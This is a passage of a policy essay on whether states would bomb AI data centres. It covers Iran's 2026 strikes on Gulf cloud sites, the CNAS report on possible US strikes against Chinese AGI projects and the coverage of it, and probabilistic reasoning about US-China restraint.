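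Effects outside the building also count if the attacker could have foreseen them. These include patients' deaths when a hospital's software fails, but not people in Dubai being unable to see their bank balances, unless that leads to something worse, such as severe hunger. The attacker will often struggle to predict these effects, because cloud companies rarely disclose which services a site supports.

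*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, concludes that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes and warns that the strikes on data centres in Tehran may also have been unlawful. Just Security considers Iran's attacks unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but finds the public evidence insufficient for a final judgement. On the known facts, Opinio Juris has the stronger argument about the Gulf strikes, because Iran had to establish the sites' military role before attacking and has not shown that it did.

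States that use commercial clouds must also do what is feasible to protect civilians from attacks on military targets, which can mean storing military data separately from hospital or bank records. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and Amazon makes self-contained ones for the Pentagon. The drawback of separation is that commercial clouds often have better chips and software than a government can provide for itself.

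All these rules concern how states fight, which is a separate question from whether they may use force in the first place. A peacetime strike on a rival's data centre would have to be lawful on both counts. Even if the site were full of military computers, the strike would face a serious legal obstacle because, as Mueller points out, merely preventive war is usually unlawful.

### Air defence, insurance and new sites

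AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, notes that AWS's physical security is designed mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. Duplicate power and internet connections help when a cable fails but are less useful if the building catches fire.

Air defence can reduce the damage but does not make a site safe. The Gulf states intercepted the vast majority of incoming weapons, but some got through. As a hypothetical example, if a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, and the enemy sends 40 at one site, there is an 87% probability that at least one will arrive. Defending data centres also uses interceptors that a government may want for air bases, oil terminals or cities. The Gulf has more than 200 data centres, so governments could not give each one its own missile defences and would have to choose which to protect.

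The effect on insurance is less clear. Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners need separate war cover. Insurers now have a real case of total loss to consider when pricing that cover, and lenders may require owners to buy it before financing a new campus. Even full insurance would pay only for a replacement and could not recover lost data or shorten the wait for chips.

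Plans for new sites have changed more visibly. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would join a planned data centre complex in the UAE with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the total, including cooling, for all the AI data centres in Epoch AI's tracker. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites six people who say the war has led the UAE to reconsider how and where to build data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the government is also considering putting them underground. Doing so would test Hendrycks and Khoja's doubts about burying the largest AI sites.

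OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the complex, but by September it had not signed a lease. The strikes cannot explain all of this delay, because the war began nine months after the announcement. Still, Soliman's conclusion in May that Iran had failed to create hesitation now looks premature.

Investors have not abandoned the region. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported in June that speakers at a forum expected major companies to stay. Vogt and Kollars describe investment flowing to Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments are committing to data centres of several gigawatts. Drones would take longer to reach a campus farther from Iran, giving defenders more warning, but ballistic missiles could still reach much of the Gulf. The Next Web reports a suggestion that Gulf states build some of their data centres in other countries. That would protect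 the compute but leave the Gulf states dependent on the host countries.

### What the case can show about two nuclear powers

The Gulf strikes remove some doubts about the fourth step of the argument for bombing, that data centres are open to attack. Cheap drones reached working sites despite air defences, and Amazon's precautions failed when several zones were hit. Neither legal objections nor the many civilians who depended on the services stopped Iran. It would be unwise to assume that states will spare data centres once a major war is under way.

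The strikes provide little evidence for the third step, that a state would start a war to avoid permanent inferiority in AI. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli attacks. It was not competing to build the best models, and it had much more urgent reasons to fight than the future of AI.

The data centres' location also made the decision easier. Iran could hurt American companies without attacking the United States itself, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Iran's short-range drones could not reach data centres in Virginia or Texas. Chinese long-range missiles could, but the United States might mistake them for nuclear missiles.

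Data centres in other countries are more exposed. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres can spread a conflict across borders. Much of the planned data-centre growth in Asia is in places that a war between the United States and China could affect. One is Johor in Malaysia, where both American and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly and think Beijing would be more likely to press the Malaysian government to cut off American companies' access. They also discuss southern Taiwan, where new data centres could give an invading force another reason to seize territory, and raise the possibility that Chinese forces would try to capture the data centres intact.

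## The August 2026 CNAS report that raised strikes on Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026, less than six months after Iran first hit Amazon's data centres, the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, which discusses striking China's. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security programme, wrote the report. *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says he worked on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president.

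Stokes wrote that if China was about to get AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes. He did not recommend carrying them out. His published recommendation is for a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene". Within about two weeks, news outlets in several languages ran headlines saying he had called for the United States to bomb China.

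### Four phases

Stokes divides the path to AGI into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

Most of the nine recommendations in CNAS's summary would make sense in the first phase. These include keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI, tracking the inputs to AGI, and raising AGI in talks with China and with allies. The scenario exercise is mainly preparation for the second phase. Stokes also wants the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI, which would matter in the third phase. In the fourth, the two states would presumably compete over whose systems other countries use, and he recommends offering those countries alternatives that are compatible with democracy.

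The phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. This would matter most in the second phase, because a government that wants to stop China on the cusp of AGI has to know that China is there. If Chinese models improved a little every month, American analysts could spend a year disagreeing about which phase had begun. Critics of MAIM found the same difficulty in drawing a red line.

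Stokes considers a case in which the United States falls behind and might resort to sabotage, whereas much of the debate about MAIM puts China in that position. The United States leads by some months, but he thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead, and he cites China's progress in robotics and other AI that controls physical machines.

### Diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and force

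In that situation, Stokes wants the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or kinetic strikes could stop China. Diplomacy would be easier if the two governments had already been talking about AGI for some time. A request to halt a project would have little chance if Washington first raised the subject when the project was nearly finished.

American spies could find out how close China was to AGI, and they could also steal the technology. Stokes argues that theft would be justified "legally and normatively" because of China's alleged history of stealing American intellectual property. But he notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to collect technological secrets. Theft also conflicts with sabotage and bombing, because copying a Chinese AGI requires the Chinese project to succeed, while they are meant to make it fail. An exercise could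 usefully examine when Washington should switch from one approach to the other.

Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's discussion of sabotage. A "laggard state" could attack the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or over a network, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Beijing would decide for itself how serious the attack was. If it ruined a project that China's leaders thought vital, they might treat it as seriously as a missile strike.

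Stokes writes that conventional munitions would be enough to bomb data centres, but that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. According to a French account, Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, the report describes force as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. American agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

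The strikes would target the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, and could include preventive strikes before China had AGI. If an early attack destroyed the site where China was training its first AGI, China might have to start again elsewhere. An attack on data centres running a finished AGI would reduce the number of copies running, but would not destroy weights stored elsewhere.

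The second phase is also a poor time to bomb, because late attacks cause shorter delays than early ones in the strike model from *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*. Force is even harder to justify if AGI brings no automatic dominance, as Stokes argues in the report, since an American president who ordered a strike would be risking a general war to prevent an advantage that China might fail to exploit. Stokes could reply that governments should prepare for bad outcomes they do not expect and that an exercise costs very little, which is a good defence of holding the exercise but not of ordering a strike.

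RAND has already run exercises on a similar subject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

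The exercise Stokes proposes would probably be just as sensitive to its assumptions. Participants would be more willing to strike in a scenario where Chinese AGI would be decisive within weeks than in one where its benefits would take ten years to arrive. The organisers would learn more by running both.

### What Stokes said at the online event

Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project. This would be closer to real preparation than a think tank's scenario exercise, because the agencies might then start collecting that intelligence.

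But it would not commit anyone to an attack. The agencies might conclude that they could not realistically get good enough evidence. Hearing that before a crisis would make it easier for a president to resist pressure for a strike.

Stokes also compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned about the weapons and then worked backwards "from the science to the policy implications". He was describing how officials should learn about a new technology, but Guancha, a Chinese news site, wrongly reported that he had likened the proposed action itself to the way earlier policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons.

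### How "consider" became "bomb"

Much of the coverage drew on a story in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Its headline, as reproduced by ludditus on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The headline fairly describes what Stokes wrote but leaves out the milder options.

Later headlines were less careful. Futurism's headline on 4 September said it was "time to consider" strikes, which made a contingency sound more immediate. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, described the think tank as proposing strikes rather than considering them. A week later, the technology site TechRadar published Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026). On the same day, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag*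 ("mad proposal", 2026) told German readers that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. The headline in the Taiwanese outlet i-Media more accurately said that the think tank had listed bombing as an option.

Some of the confusion came from mixing the report's text with remarks from the event. Wilkins quotes the report's sentence about bombing crossing a threshold, then presents Stokes's spoken remark about thinking through "the particulars of that" as if it came next. Stokes had been talking about the intelligence that agencies would need, but readers could easily conclude that the report recommended officials work out the details of a bombing campaign.

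The full report does discuss preventive strikes on a nuclear power, though, so the journalists did not invent them. CNAS's own summary errs the other way by leaving them out. None of its nine recommendations mentions force, and a reader would learn only that Washington might "intervene", which could mean anything from a diplomatic protest to an air raid. The summary should have mentioned the strikes.

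### Hartung's charge of recklessness

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He said attacking data centres because of how China "might or might not" use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

Stokes and Hartung disagree less about the danger of war than the coverage suggests, because Stokes accepts that it exists. Hartung's point about future use is harder to answer, because satellites cannot show what China will train at a site or how it will use the resulting models. Washington would have better evidence if it waited, but a preventive strike has to come before the danger is clear.

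The exercise might help if its organisers took Hartung's objection seriously. They could give participants the incomplete and contradictory intelligence that a real president would have, and record how often the participants wanted to bomb a harmless project. Telling them that China was three months from AGI would remove the main difficulty.

Stokes's other work does not suggest that he is eager for a confrontation. Stokes and Remler (2026) argued in May for US-China talks on military AI. They thought successful talks would reduce the risk of superpower conflict, and that if China walked out, Washington would at least look responsible. At the September event, Stokes hoped both governments would find their coming talks on AI "constructive", but did not expect a breakthrough.

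### Hu Xijin's call for retaliation

The most aggressive reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. On 4 September, Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He said it should attack American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. For the targets in the United States, he suggested intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, which he thought China could easily afford at a few hundred million yuan each.

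Hu called himself a private citizen and retired journalist, and said that neither side's officials discuss such extreme showdowns in public. His article is therefore not a statement of Chinese policy, but he has a large audience and long experience of what the authorities will tolerate.

He is arguing for deterrence by punishment. He thinks Washington might attack if it believed it could destroy the data centres and that China would not strike back in kind. He wants nobody in Washington to believe this, and says his harsh language is meant to prevent a war.

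The threat he proposes would be dangerous to carry out, because American commanders might mistake the missiles for nuclear ones, the problem Delaney raised about MAIM. This ambiguity could make the threat more frightening, but carrying it out could start a nuclear war in response to the destruction of some buildings. Attacking American data centres elsewhere in Asia would also harm the countries that host them, some of which might otherwise have stayed neutral.

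Hu also repeated his demand that China quickly build up to more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use. The Pentagon expects China to pass that number by 2030, and Hu hopes it will do so sooner. He had made this argument many times before, and the CNAS report gave him another reason for it.

Other Chinese commentary was milder. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city, under a headline that attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety. The text of Guancha's article said that a think-tank report is not a government decision, that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere, and that technological competition is no reason for war.

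### Whether the report is evidence of American planning

Hu warned readers not to dismiss Stokes's ideas as one man's fantasy. CNAS has long advised the US government on China, and one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. Stokes might return to government too. These are good reasons to think that people with influence on a future administration have considered strikes, but they are weak evidence about the current administration. Stokes's service under then-Vice President Biden ended by January 2017 at the latest, and the Trump administration has no obligation to follow a CNAS report.

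Stokes's remarks at the event are, if anything, slight evidence that no plans exist yet. He said that agencies should begin assessing the intelligence they needed, which he would have had little reason to say if he thought they had already done so. But he works outside government and might not know about secret preparations.

In the 1960s the Joint Chiefs drew up a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites, which became public only decades later and which the United States never carried out. The Pentagon could likewise be studying strikes on Chinese data centres today without any public sign of it, and even a detailed plan would not mean that a president intended to use it.

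A CNAS commentary for The Dispatch (2025) had already mentioned military pre-emption as one of the proposals for dealing with AGI. It urged humility, on the grounds that nobody knew whether AGI was possible or what it would do. Frelinger and Mueller at RAND, another mainstream institute, prefer to rely on resilience. Strikes are thus an unpopular idea among several that Washington's security experts discuss.

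Chinese officials may be less sure of this, especially if they know the report mainly from headlines. They could respond by hiding data centres, spreading them out or restricting what developers publish. American agencies would then find it harder to get the intelligence Stokes wants them to have before anyone considers an attack.

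## Why the United States and China have not struck each other's data centres

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the United States or China using force against the other's AI facilities. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* takes this as a sign that both governments have mostly overlooked the prospect of military domination through superintelligence. If either expected its rival to dominate it permanently, it would presumably have done something drastic by now. But a government may think AI is decisive and still decide that bombing a nuclear-armed rival is a bad way to deny it the technology.

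### Hacking, theft and the public record

The known hostile acts between the two countries are cases of hacking and alleged theft. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY. According to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026), the alleged targets included NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve.

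China's Foreign Ministry denied the charge the next day and repeated one of its own. Feng (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* that the ministry accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and of preparing to disrupt the centre later. Chinese security officials had first made the accusation in October 2025, and the ministry said Washington had never answered it.

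None of these named targets is an AI facility. But data centres depend on power and communications, so a state that has secretly gained access to a rival's infrastructure could use that access against the rival's AI in a war. If both accusations are true, each country has at least prepared for attacks that would be useful against data centres, though it would probably have done so even if AI were not a concern.

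Theft is better documented than sabotage. In September, China rejected American allegations that its developers were distilling American models (China Daily, *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, 2026). *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026), published on a partisan American website, has "sabotage" in its subtitle, but it mainly accuses Chinese firms of stealing trade secrets and trying to stir up American worries about data centres. Neither is an attack on a data centre. Copying a model leaves the original running, and a government that relies on copying has some reason to want the original developer to succeed.

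### What secrecy could hide

Sabotage of a training run might stay secret in a way that a missile strike could hardly do, because large runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips and coding mistakes. Fearon, writing about military systems in Kreps and colleagues, notes that when a system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy or its own error caused the failure. An AI developer would have the same difficulty. A company that did find sabotage might also keep quiet to protect its customers' confidence or the government's investigation.

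It may also be getting easier to hide an attack. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, operated for some time before outsiders learned of it, but its targets knew much less about computer security than a leading AI developer should.

Either country may have delayed the other's training by a few weeks without anyone outside government knowing, but a secret campaign that set a whole country back by a year would be much harder to reconcile with the public evidence. American developers kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, and Chinese models stayed within months of them. Mueller also points out in the same RAND volume that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may have smaller effects.

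### Four reasons to attack or hold back

Burdette and Demelash's work at RAND separates how much a government fears a rival's AI from the other things that affect whether it attacks. Clark quotes their list of the main variables, which come to four questions:

1. What shift in the balance of power does the government expect?
2. How well would the available kinds of preventive attack work?
3. What would they cost?
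4. Does conflict with the rival seem inevitable anyway? This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

Only the expected shift measures how much the government thinks AI matters. The other three can still decide whether it attacks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government rates losing the AI race and fighting a general war as losses of 100 each. It expects an attack to avert only a fifth of the first loss, because the rival would rebuild, so the attack is worth 20. If the attack carries a 30% chance of general war, the expected loss from war is 30, and the government holds back even though it considers losing the race as bad as a general war.

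Now suppose the same government expects a 20% chance of war even if it does not attack. Attacking raises that to 30%, so it adds only ten percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 10. The attack is still worth 20, so the government goes ahead because its opinion of the rival has changed, even though its opinion of AI is the same.

### How the four variables apply to Washington and Beijing

In the strike model, a late attack on several dozen sites gains a few years at most, which is less than a frightened government might hope. Fearon adds that if each side has hackers inside the other's military networks, neither can be confident that its own weapons will work as planned, which is a reason to doubt any complicated operation. Fearon suggests that this could be a mild force for peace if the two sides are about equally good at hacking.

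Both governments also have alternatives to a strike. China can copy published methods, hire researchers, steal secrets and build its own chips, while the United States can tighten export controls. These measures can continue for years and are much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

An effective strike would risk severe retaliation. Mueller writes that crippling the American AI industry by force would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks", so American nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to deter it. China's forces do the same for Chinese data centres, and Hu Xijin's call for missile strikes in reply is a crude version of the same threat. Nuclear weapons are best at deterring the larger attacks that could change the AI race. A single raid might be small enough to avoid a nuclear response, but it would also do little to slow the victim's AI.

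A threat to retaliate only against data centres might not deter an attack on them. A state that is losing the race might accept losing some of its own data centres to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. Threats against other targets could deter such a state, but it might doubt that the leader would carry them out.

Neither government seems to think war is inevitable. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), their November meeting covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, and they agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January. This is only modest evidence, because governments sometimes trade with countries they later fight. It would count for little in a crisis over Taiwan, when both might come to expect war for reasons unrelated to AI.

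That leaves the expected shift in power. A government may expect AI to be decisive eventually and still think it has time to respond. Delaney argues that if AI takes months or years to pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence, China will probably notice and be able to respond. A sudden breakthrough could leave China too little time, although Delaney thinks this would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far.

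The trailing country may also doubt that the danger is real. Patell and Guest note that a rival of the United States might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether Washington is on course to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would put the danger at 12.5%. It might also expect any American advantage to be temporary. That risk of subjugation is frightening, but a government could easily prefer it to the consequences of bombing the United States.

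Finally, neither country has a monopoly on AGI, so the situation in which Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely has not yet occurred. They think preventive war is unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve such a monopoly than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper, keeps both conclusions. If the United States gets a monopoly, it could become the more likely attacker.

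### What the absence of strikes can reveal

An observer can use probability theory to work out how much a government's restraint should change their estimate of whether it considers AI decisive. Suppose that, before looking at the record, the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it does. The observer also thinks that a government which does not consider AI decisive is 99.9% likely to refrain from striking, because it would have little reason to bomb a data centre except in a war about something else.

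Out of 1,000 governments that match this description, 200 would think AI is decisive and 800 would not. About 799 of the 800 would not strike. If governments that think AI is decisive are 95% likely to hold back, 190 of the 200 would not strike either. That makes 989 governments that do not strike, of which 190, or about 19%, think AI is decisive. An observer who sees no strike has therefore learned almost nothing, because the chance was already 20%.

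If governments that think AI is decisive are only 50% likely to hold back, 100 of the 200 do not strike. The chance then falls to 100 out of 899, or about 11%. The result depends on this one assumption:

| Chance that a government which thinks AI is decisive does not strike | Chance that the government thinks AI is decisive, given no strike |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19.9% |
| 95% | 19.2% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
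| 50% | 11.1% |
| 21% | 5.0% |

To bring the 20% down to 5%, an observer would have to believe that a government which thinks AI is decisive had a 79% chance of striking by now. An observer who starts at 50% would end at about 49% under the 95% assumption and 33% under the 50% assumption.

The evidence on the effectiveness and consequences of a strike suggests a probability close to 95%, and perhaps higher, that such a government would not have attacked by the end of 2026. A probability of 50% would mean it was as likely as not to have attacked a nuclear power by then, to gain a few years at most, while neither side had AGI. The United States did not bomb China's nuclear sites even in 1963–64, when China could not have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. The case for a high probability is especially strong for China, because a first strike would be almost infeasible. The United States could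 strike more effectively, but it is ahead and can still hope to win the race without a war.

However, 100% would be too high. Mueller argues that strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation deterred attacks on nuclear programmes, although the countries in their data had no nuclear weapons.

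The absence of strikes becomes stronger evidence as time passes, but slowly. Suppose the 95% and 99.9% figures apply to each year separately. Four years without a strike, roughly the time since the first broad chip controls in October 2022, would lower the 20% to about 17%. This probably overstates the effect, because a government that expects AI to become decisive in 2030 had little reason to bomb data centres in 2022.

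Covert sabotage requires one more assumption, because only some of it becomes public. Suppose that half of the governments that think AI is decisive would secretly sabotage a rival, that one in 20 of the others would, and that one case in five becomes public. Then 180 of the 200 governments that think AI is decisive would have no known sabotage, compared with 792 of the other 800. Among governments with no known sabotage, the share that think AI is decisive would be 18.5%, down only slightly from 20%. Even a fairly strong tendency to sabotage rivals would therefore be hard to detect from public information.

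The conclusion in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* may still be right, but the absence of strikes does very little to support it. The two governments' spending, sales and statements are better evidence of whether it is right.

### Spending and chip sales

Huge sums are going into AI, but most of the American money is private. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a projection of $200 billion a year in private investment. Such investment shows how much investors expect AI to earn, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the president thinks AI will decide the country's survival.

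The US government has spent comparatively little directly on frontier models. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, whereas a single large data centre costs tens of billions. If Washington thought that superintelligence would soon determine which country survived, one might expect it to run its own programme, as it did with the atomic bomb. But it may be satisfied that the companies are already doing the work.

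Beijing may not make the same distinction between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These Chinese researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Private spending could therefore alarm China's armed forces even if the White House was not involved.

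Chip sales are better evidence of what the two governments expect from AI, because both governments control them. Washington has been willing to license H200 sales to China for a 25% fee. If it expected a lead in compute to bring a decisive advantage within a few years, it would be selling part of that advantage very cheaply. Officials did argue that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but that argument makes much more sense if they expected a long competition than if they expected superintelligence in two years.

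Washington then tightened its rules in November, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The change is consistent with some US officials taking AI's military importance much more seriously than others, so the government may not have a single view of it.

China's choices also suggest that its leaders do not expect a short race to superintelligence. Beijing kept out large numbers of American chips that its own developers wanted. A leadership afraid of losing such a race would probably have taken every chip it could get and worried about independence later. Refusing them is reasonable for a leadership that expects decades of competition and wants a domestic chip industry. Beijing might also have feared hidden means of surveillance or control in the chips, so the refusals do not prove that it dismisses superintelligence. But they are stronger evidence of what it believes than the fact that it has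 not bombed data centres in Virginia.

### What Trump and Xi said and agreed in 2026

The two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and went further in September, when Xi made a state visit to the United States. *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, says that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. A government could use such a channel to explain, for example, that a strange cyberattack came from a malfunctioning AI system and not from its armed forces.

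The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's statement referred to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements. The name is therefore no evidence that either leader expects machines vastly better than humans at nearly everything.

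*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. They still differed in November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

These remarks are mostly about whether AI is safe, and a leader can think AI is harmless to humanity but decisive in war. Xi's remarks are also compatible with either view of AI's military importance. Public statements are weak evidence in any case, because a leader who feared subjugation might avoid saying so, and one who expected a decisive lead would have good reason not to frighten the rival.

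Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence and had talked about it, but had not discussed exactly what it meant. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

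*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It is hard to see how either could check whether a person or a program had made a decision inside the other's command system.

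Even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave the main motive for preventive attack in place. It could stop an AI system from starting a war by itself, but it would not stop a president from using an AI-designed weapon to disarm a rival, because a human would have made that decision. Bessent also kept the agreement separate from the competition over who has the best AI.

A promise meant to ease the fear of domination would have to cover how a country used its lead. Patell and Guest examine how Washington could commit itself not to threaten other states' survival, and find two main difficulties. Consequences that seem serious today, such as a damaged reputation, might not restrain a country that AI had made enormously more powerful. The people in charge could also change, or change their minds once domination became possible. But Washington may not need to convince Beijing completely, because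 if China already doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, a little more confidence in American intentions might be enough to keep it from attacking.

The talks suggest that both governments see AI as important enough for their leaders to discuss and dangerous enough to need some rules. They do not show that either sees it as a matter of national survival, since countries also set up hotlines and talks for many lesser dangers.

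### AGI or broad adoption in Beijing

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, and the Chinese cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits that account. The plan is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services, and it aims for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027.

Some Chinese companies have grander aims. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about building superintelligence. A government can support these aims as well as the use of AI in factories, since the same chips and engineers help with both.

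Beijing's willingness to strike American data centres probably depends on which view is right. If it mainly wants adoption, an American lead of seven months is a nuisance that it can reduce by copying, and destroying the data centres would cut off a source of ideas. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by a private American company. If Beijing is instead racing to AGI because it expects the winner to dominate, each month of American lead is more threatening and Beijing is less likely to hold back.

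So far, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government's main aim is AI adoption. Beijing has published detailed plans for it, and its limits on chip imports would be odd if it were in a desperate race. The evidence is weaker on what Chinese leaders privately expect, and public plans would not reveal a secret project. Delaney's 70% estimate that China will expect disempowerment is broadly consistent with this, because it concerns how China will react as AI advances. Even if the present leaders are relaxed now, they could be alarmed in 2028.

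### How belief in a lasting lead raises the risk

Burdette and Demelash, as quoted by Clark, find that a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever gets AGI first. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight.

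Clark argues that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become would help them prepare for it, but could also persuade them that they must not come second. Mueller advises the US government not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States is ahead of an insecure rival. He concedes that the government has little influence over how that potential is portrayed, because AI companies have a strong incentive to attract investors with dramatic predictions.

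According to an English abstract republished in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("geopolitical risks in a race to AGI"), uncertainty could increase the pressure for preventive action because leaders might imagine the worst. It could also make them reluctant to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing they do not know. This reluctance may explain much of the restraint so far. If so, clear evidence that AGI was close could end that restraint suddenly.

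Researchers at RAND have also used game theory to study how beliefs affect the race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by doing less to reduce risks. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives the larger reward, while the other gains something from using the technology later. Neither knows what the other will choose.

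If the United States and China both think the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk of going faster, both accelerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because either would lose out by slowing down alone, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. If they think the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

This model has no option to attack, but Root (2026) adds one in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model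 also counts shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

The public record does not show the mutual sabotage that Root's simplest model predicts. The sabotage may be secret, or the model may be wrong about the countries' incentives. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a government that expects to use AI gradually and copy most advances gains much less from sabotage than one racing for decisive weapons. The incident channel is a small step towards cooperation on shared dangers, though it is far from an agreement to slow AI development.

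Similarly, in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage were more aggressive. Neither the models nor the exercises can show how often real governments would attack, because their designers choose the rewards or the scenario. But both suggest that the present restraint depends partly on governments not believing in a large and lasting advantage.

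### Preparing to ride out the transition

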